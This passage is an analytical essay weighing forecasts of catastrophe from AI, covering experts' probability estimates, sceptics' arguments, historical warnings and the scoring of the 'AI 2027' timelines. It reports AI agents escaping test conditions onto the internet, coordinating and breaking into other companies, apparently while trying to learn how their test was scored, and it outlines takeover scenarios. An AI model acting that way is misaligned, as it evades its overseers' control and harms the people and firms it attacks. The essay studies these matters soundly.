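Shlegeris's 20% is the easiest to misquote. As Wennerberg reproduces it, the figure is the chance that misaligned AI stops a reader from "going about life normally" within a year. That includes death and enslavement, but also collateral damage, such as Shlegeris's examples of released bioweapons and major wars. Because nearly all of humanity could survive such a disruption, people could score this forecast afterward, unlike one about extinction, though they might disagree about whether a given war counted. If November 2027 passes without such a disruption, that outcome will have been 1.25 times as likely if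 there was no risk as it was under Shlegeris's estimate.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributes nearly the same sentence to Christiano, in a lecture in Toronto. Five days earlier, Wennerberg had attributed it to a written post by Shlegeris and described a New York Times reporter's reply to the post. Wennerberg's version is more likely to be right, and reading the post would settle the question. Wilkins also opens by saying that the odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be no better than a coin toss. In the quotation that follows, Christiano gave even odds of a takeover *if* developers went as fast as they could in the easiest way. The opening leaves out this condition and adds a time frame.

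Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world, with people no more able to stop them than one person could stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

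He also said that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his statement implies a chance of about 25% or more for an average listener. In an interview the same month, he gave a one-in-three chance that superhuman AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slowed progress (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That figure is about AI's capability rather than its behaviour, so it belongs in a separate row.

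According to Axios, Coxon also wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private. On the coding sheet, this claim has unnamed speakers, no number for "many", and no probability. It describes what staff already believed in 2026, so a list of doom predictions compiled in 2036 should not include it.

The interest column needs care because interests can pull people in different directions. An employee with shares might gain from making the product sound powerful, but Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Groups that study AI safety depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Christiano helps to oversee OpenAI, yet he says its industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which does not obviously benefit the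 company. Doubters have interests too, such as Andreessen's investments. An interest is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, but it can't settle whether the claim is true.

### The sceptics

A fair test of a sceptical argument is to apply it to a warning that proved right. If the argument would have dismissed that warning too, it may still be correct about AI, but it needs extra support.

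**AI as a normal technology.** In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will matter about as much as electricity did. They expect it to spread as slowly, because firms and public services take decades to reorganise around a new tool, which would give people time to notice harm and correct it. Much of the LEAP panel has a similar view of AI's importance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the experts gave their highest probability, 35%, to AI being the technology of the century by 2040, like electricity. But they also gave 24% to an impact on the scale of agriculture and 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans.

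In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) makes a related argument from physics. He grants that superhuman AI could exist and have the wrong goals, but says that people who forecast extinction spend thousands of words on the software and a few paragraphs on how it would kill everyone. He argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes years, and that preparing a simultaneous worldwide attack without anybody noticing is extremely hard. He mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI kills humanity in 2030.

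Physical obstacles also seemed to rule out the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical because separating enough uranium would mean turning a whole country into a factory. The American government then built something close to that, and Szilard's warning proved right within six years. Kaveh therefore needs to point to obstacles that money can't remove, and travel times and the difficulty of keeping a huge plot secret may qualify. They count strongly against extinction by 2030 but much less against the takeover Christiano describes, which depends more on controlling existing institutions than on building new factories. Slow adoption doesn't guarantee safety either, since CFCs were a normal technology that spread over decades and still damaged the ozone layer.

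In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but objects to journalists treating them as authorities. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could happen, he pointed to the summer's hacking by OpenAI's agents, which anybody could have read about. Nobody asked how Hubinger reached 10%, a number that seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air". Ball says insiders also exaggerate AI's benefits, as when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecast an end to all disease in a decade or so. He argues that fraud and deepfakes get too little attention.

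Ball is right that inside knowledge has to show up as evidence. Hubinger gave a number without a calculation, so the coding sheet should treat it as one informed person's belief. But the same standard would also have ruled out the warning from Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters. On 27 January 1986 they argued against launching Challenger in the cold, but they couldn't say how likely the seals were to fail, and their managers overruled them. Challenger broke up the next day. Insiders are sometimes the only people who have seen the fault, so it is useful to ask AI researchers what they have observed that outsiders haven't.

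Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks charts and simulations make old fears look falsely objective. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) draws a line from Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* to *AI 2027*, and adds a point specific to AI. AI forecasters draw on what engineers and executives at AI companies say they intend to build, and investors are giving those companies trillions of dollars to build it. He calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". When one of them correctly predicts the next year's AI systems, this shows that the companies are keeping to their plans.

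This is a good reason not to treat correct forecasts of AI abilities as evidence for the forecast of extinction, since companies can plan to build those abilities but no company's roadmap includes extinction. Recht does say the companies want a "machine god", whether it kills people or keeps them as pets, but he offers no evidence that anyone wants the killing. Still, his argument offers little reassurance. A scenario is more dangerous if well-funded engineers are carrying out its early steps than if it is idle speculation, and Recht himself says their desires should scare us. His suspicion of computed forecasts would also have counted against the Charney group's 1979 estimate of warming, which came from models and has held up well.

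In an April 2026 Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor asks why predictions that technology will destroy civilisation are so popular. He finds almost none before 1914. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took no notice. After the First World War, fear of the next war was everywhere, and since then the feared cause has changed every few decades while the predictions have stayed popular. By his account, thinkers first make a usually sound case that something would be fatal at its extreme. Some of them then give a vivid account of it happening within a decade or two, on much weaker grounds, and popular writers drop the caveats. The public loses interest after 20 or 30 years.

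Public demand for a warning can explain why it spreads, but not whether it is true. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Landau-Taylor calls this an overestimate, since the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, no larger a share than the Thirty Years' War did. But the war came within seven years, bombers burned whole cities, and tens of millions died. Anyone who had dismissed Baldwin's warning because it fed a public appetite would have been right that European civilisation would survive, but badly wrong about the danger of war.

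Landau-Taylor's stronger point is his objection to the leap from "possible" to "soon". Much of the dispute about AI is over timing. The median LEAP expert expects human-level AI in 2050, if it arrives this century. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects an AI that can match a laboratory's own researchers during 2027, according to Wennerberg. A good argument that AI could be deadly is not evidence for a date, so a checker should ask for that evidence separately. Landau-Taylor is less convincing when he dismisses surveys because nobody has shown that they can predict such an event. That is a reason to distrust the 5%, but it is equally a reason to distrust anyone who is sure the right figure is near zero, and to distrust his own impression that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close".

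### AI risk beside four earlier warnings

The table compares AI risk in late 2026 with four warnings as they stood when people were debating them: cooling in the early 1970s, famine in the late 1960s, acid rain around 1980 and ozone between 1974 and 1985. None of the four matches AI risk on every row.

| | Cooling | Famine | Acid rain | Ozone | AI risk | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
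| Experts concerned | A small minority | Most worried, few as certain as Ehrlich | Most, about lakes | Many, with estimates of the loss rising and falling | Half give 5% or more, few are near certain | Famine |
| Organised dissent | Little | Some economists | Coal and power companies | CFC makers | Investors, some AI companies and academics | Acid rain |
| Observed early signs | Slight measured cooling | Droughts and chronic hunger | Lakes without fish | None until the hole | Agents escaping test conditions | Cooling |
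| Remedy available | Cleaner chimneys | New seeds, fertiliser, family planning | Cleaner chimneys | Substitutes and a treaty | Limits on development, but no known technical fix | Ozone, in part |
| Cost of a false alarm | Low | High, through coercion | Moderate, repaid in health | Low | Low for testing, high for a long halt | Famine |

On the first row, AI resembles famine because concern is common and certainty isn't. The presidential advisers of 1967 were worried but didn't share Ehrlich's forecast, and the median AI researcher is likewise less certain of catastrophe than Yudkowsky. On dissent, AI most resembles acid rain, where companies with money at stake argued alongside independent scientists who doubted the scale of the damage. Unlike the power companies, though, the heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement that their own technology might end humanity.

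People disagree most about the early signs row. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe a summer in which OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet, coordinated with one another and broke into other companies. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's reply that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet open by mistake, and that staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been watching. The evaluator METR investigated in August 2026 and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. The incidents show that developers don't reliably control today's systems, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a future system would try to kill anyone. Like the cooling that weather stations had measured, they are real but don't settle what comes next.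 This row can also change quickly. In 1984, a checker would have written "none" for ozone, a year before the British team reported the Antarctic hole.

Ozone depletion is the closest precedent for a remedy for AI risk because a few companies made most of the chemicals and every country shared the consequences. Governments have some power over AI companies too. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union will block a model's first release on safety grounds by 2030. But CFC makers had substitutes to sell, while nobody has a safe substitute for superhuman AI, and according to Hubinger, Anthropic doesn't yet know how to make one.

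The harm from a false alarm depends on how governments respond. In the response to fears of overpopulation, voluntary clinics did little harm, but forced sterilisation did a great deal. Requiring companies to test models before release would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. A worldwide halt lasting decades could delay medical treatments, and governments would have to police computing to enforce it. Even if Hassabis is wildly optimistic about ending disease, missing out on a small part of what he promises would be a large loss.

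## Predictions about AI that have already come due

People have made forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and the dates for many of them have passed. These forecasts are a closer comparison for AI risk than famine forecasts, because they concern the same technology and often come from the same people. Doubters think this record is bad. At the 2024 DealBook Summit, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", since companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. To test this claim, the checker fills in the coding sheet for each alleged false alarm.

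### The alleged false alarms

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI gave no probability or date. It called withholding the full version an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The words "too dangerous" don't appear in the announcement but come from headlines such as Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), published the next day.

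OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the samples. By then, more than five other groups had built their own copies. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

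GPT-2 did little known harm, and OpenAI was arguably too cautious about releasing it, as some researchers thought at the time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out a case for releasing the model but leaves open whether OpenAI should have. The warning did not concern extinction. It was partly right about the technology, since later models made machine-written spam common, but it was premature for GPT-2.

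The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is closer to the subject. In it, the campaign group Future of Life Institute asked AI companies on 22 March 2023 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute raised its most severe harm as a question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter gives no probability or date for any catastrophe. The institute also wrote in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the necessary rules would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. Companies didn't pause, and there was no loss of control of civilisation in the following six months, but the institute hadn't forecast one.

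The early proposals to regulate models above a fixed amount of computing are harder to defend. They use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough measure of a model's power. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, put models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10^23 to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta had already let anyone download a model above the lower limit. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, drafted a definition that covered any model scoring 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Critics pointed out that the free version of ChatGPT scored about that well. The group answered that it had deliberately set the line well before catastrophe so that the government could refuse permission in time. Also in 2023, two US senators proposed licences for models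 like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).

Whoever proposes a threshold for regulating models is judging where danger might begin, not predicting that a model above it will kill people. Companies have since released many models trained with far more than 10^23 operations, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale these groups feared. The lowest thresholds were mistakes and would have burdened thousands of hobbyists. The coding sheet should record them as bad policy advice, with "none stated" under date and probability.

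### A search for failed predictions

In late 2024 a writer who shares the worry about AI asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong. None of the replies contained one. The writer also found no such prediction in five published accusations of crying wolf. Some critics had included Geoffrey Hinton in their accusations, but he said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't fail before 2043.

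The closest match was a report that StopAI, a protest group, had once claimed on its website that every model above 10^23 operations risked sudden human extinction, and had later removed the claim. The writer couldn't verify this, so the coding sheet lists it as "untraced" until somebody finds an archived copy.

This is useful evidence that few predictions of AI doom have failed, but the search was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were already worried about AI. The standard also excluded vague alarm, which is much of what the public hears. Few warnings about AI are old enough to have expired, so the lack of failures means little.

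The search also missed a 1999 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would by default lead to human extinction. He wanted to build a superhuman AI quickly to prevent this. He has since disowned his writing from that period, and the hazard wasn't AI. But the case belongs on the sheet beside Ehrlich's because it was a prediction of extinction with a date, and it was wrong.

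### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasts of AI's abilities have a much longer record than forecasts of catastrophe, and the early ones were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer solved an algebra problem from the 1930s in 1996, and another beat the world chess champion in 1997, so both forecasts were about thirty years too early. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said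 he had been misquoted, so a careful list would use the 1967 sentence.

Simon and Minsky were leading experts, and they meant these forecasts as good news. Their record is the best historical reason to distrust anyone who predicts human-level AI by a near date.

Since 2021 the most common error has been to underestimate AI progress. That year the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on standard AI tests. They expected the best model to get 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it got 50.3%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Yann LeCun said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that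 an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

The longer-range forecasts have moved in the same direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, using comparisons such as the amount a brain performs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2023 revision that allowed for AI improving itself moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and Scott Alexander now feels that even 2043 is late. Neither date has passed, so the forecast has been revised but has not so far failed.

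Forecasts for 2025 had mixed results. Respondents to one survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

Experts predicted AI advances decades too early in the 1960s and years too late around 2021. Citing only Simon can make every AI forecast look like hype, and the mathematics scores alone can make it seem that every sceptic fails to see progress coming.

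### "AI 2027" and its dates

The most closely watched AI forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others published in April 2025. It describes an AI company that automates its own research during 2027 and loses control of the result. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, had published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026 in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that nearly all of that earlier forecast was right. He is assessing his co-author's work, but he does list errors. Kokotajlo had predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

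The year in the title is a *mode*, the single most likely year. It can be years away from the *median*, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose somebody gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

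AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives median arrival years for a "superhuman coder", the first big milestone. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050. A colleague's was 2028, and the combined median of three professional forecasters was 2033. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to make the main events the most likely ones, then added details they knew were improbable.

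In the table from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at practically all mental work.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070, inferred from another forecast | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
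| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that AI doom had been postponed. AI Futures Project objected that reporters had compared the old mode with a new median, but admitted that it hadn't displayed its medians prominently. The objection is fair up to a point, but AI 2027 had that year in its title when neither of the project's own medians was 2027, so readers could be expected to take it as the forecast. The medians had also moved later, Kokotajlo's by two or three years, largely because of an improved model. An outside critic had found mistakes in the first model, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland paid a $500 bounty, though they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

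During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

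The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress. These milestones differ, so a checker who lists all the dates in one column will see jumps that partly reflect changes in what is being predicted.

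### How the scenario has scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each measurable prediction with what happened and expressed the result as a speed, where 1 means exactly on schedule. They estimated the overall speed at about 0.65 in February and nearer 0.75 in July. The SWE-bench Verified score was behind schedule, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

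The grading leaves room for judgement. Progress in the length of programming task that AI can complete was 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted speed, depending on whether it is compared with the trajectory the forecasters meant to publish or the mistaken one on their graph. An outside blogger at Second Thoughts wrote that the companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and was told that this figure averaged revenue, which was ahead, with company valuations, which had lagged. The spreadsheet of individual predictions is a better basis for an independent score than the total.

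Outsiders are also less sure about the new dates. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that many people needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been telling them for months.

The scenario has been fairly accurate about AI's abilities and a little less accurate about speed. The deaths it describes come in 2030, so that part is untested.

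### Can a hedged warning fail?

Forecasters who publish probabilities for a range of dates can be tested against events. Doubters object that a forecaster who gives probabilities can never be proved wrong, which is nearly true of a single 10% warning like Hubinger's. But in August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would exist by April 2030, and Lifland gave about 50%. If it doesn't exist by then, Lifland's forecast will have made that outcome about five times as likely as Kokotajlo's did (50% against 10%), and readers should trust Kokotajlo less.

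In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and his colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. If METR is right, the model badly underestimated the speedup. Lifland and his colleagues wrote that they couldn't yet say why.

Forecasters can excuse a failed forecast more easily with its conditions than with its probabilities. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as they technically can. This is reasonable, because the forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown and can't be blamed for a failed forecast if they get one. But almost any year will contain some delay that they could point to afterwards, so they should say now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

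McKenzie demanded a date from Yudkowsky, which is harder to provide, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give one. His position is coherent, since a person can know that a dam is unsound without knowing when it will break. But like anyone who gives an undated warning, he should name some other observation that would lower his estimate.

The writer who searched for failed predictions thinks it will be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if no AI able to disempower humanity has appeared within ten years, by early 2035. The writer also advised the movement to make fewer and less specific forecasts, so that it would be less open to that accusation. Following this advice would protect the movement's reputation by making the doubters' complaint true.

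Sceptics can also make predictions with deadlines. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 announcement, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks, such as writing a book of Pulitzer quality, by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to expect a gain (20,000/22,000).

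| Current claim | Who and when | Due | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI", at Nobel level in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Spring 2027 | No model anywhere works at that level on its own for days or weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 | The leading company still needs its human researchers |
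| 35–65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 | The same | End of 2027 | Nothing much, since either result fits |
| AI can't do eight of the ten tasks | Marcus, December 2024 | End of 2027 | The judges count eight |
| 90% chance of an automated coder | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | April 2030 | Companies still need human programmers |
| AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Hinton, 2023 | 2043 | No such AI by then |

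The first row will be an unusually clear test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's loosely worded prediction in a form that can be checked, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood, where Shlegeris works, is not complacent about AI, so a miss would count against Anthropic's forecasting and not against people worried about AI in general.

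Every row in the table concerns ability. The dated warnings of catastrophe, such as Shlegeris's for November 2027, mostly give probabilities so low that a year without catastrophe will be little evidence against them. The arrival of the predicted abilities could allow a stronger test. Lifland and his colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would leave people in an "extremely bad position". If such systems arrive, and several companies run them for years without special precautions and without losing control, that would count against the warning much more than another missed date would.
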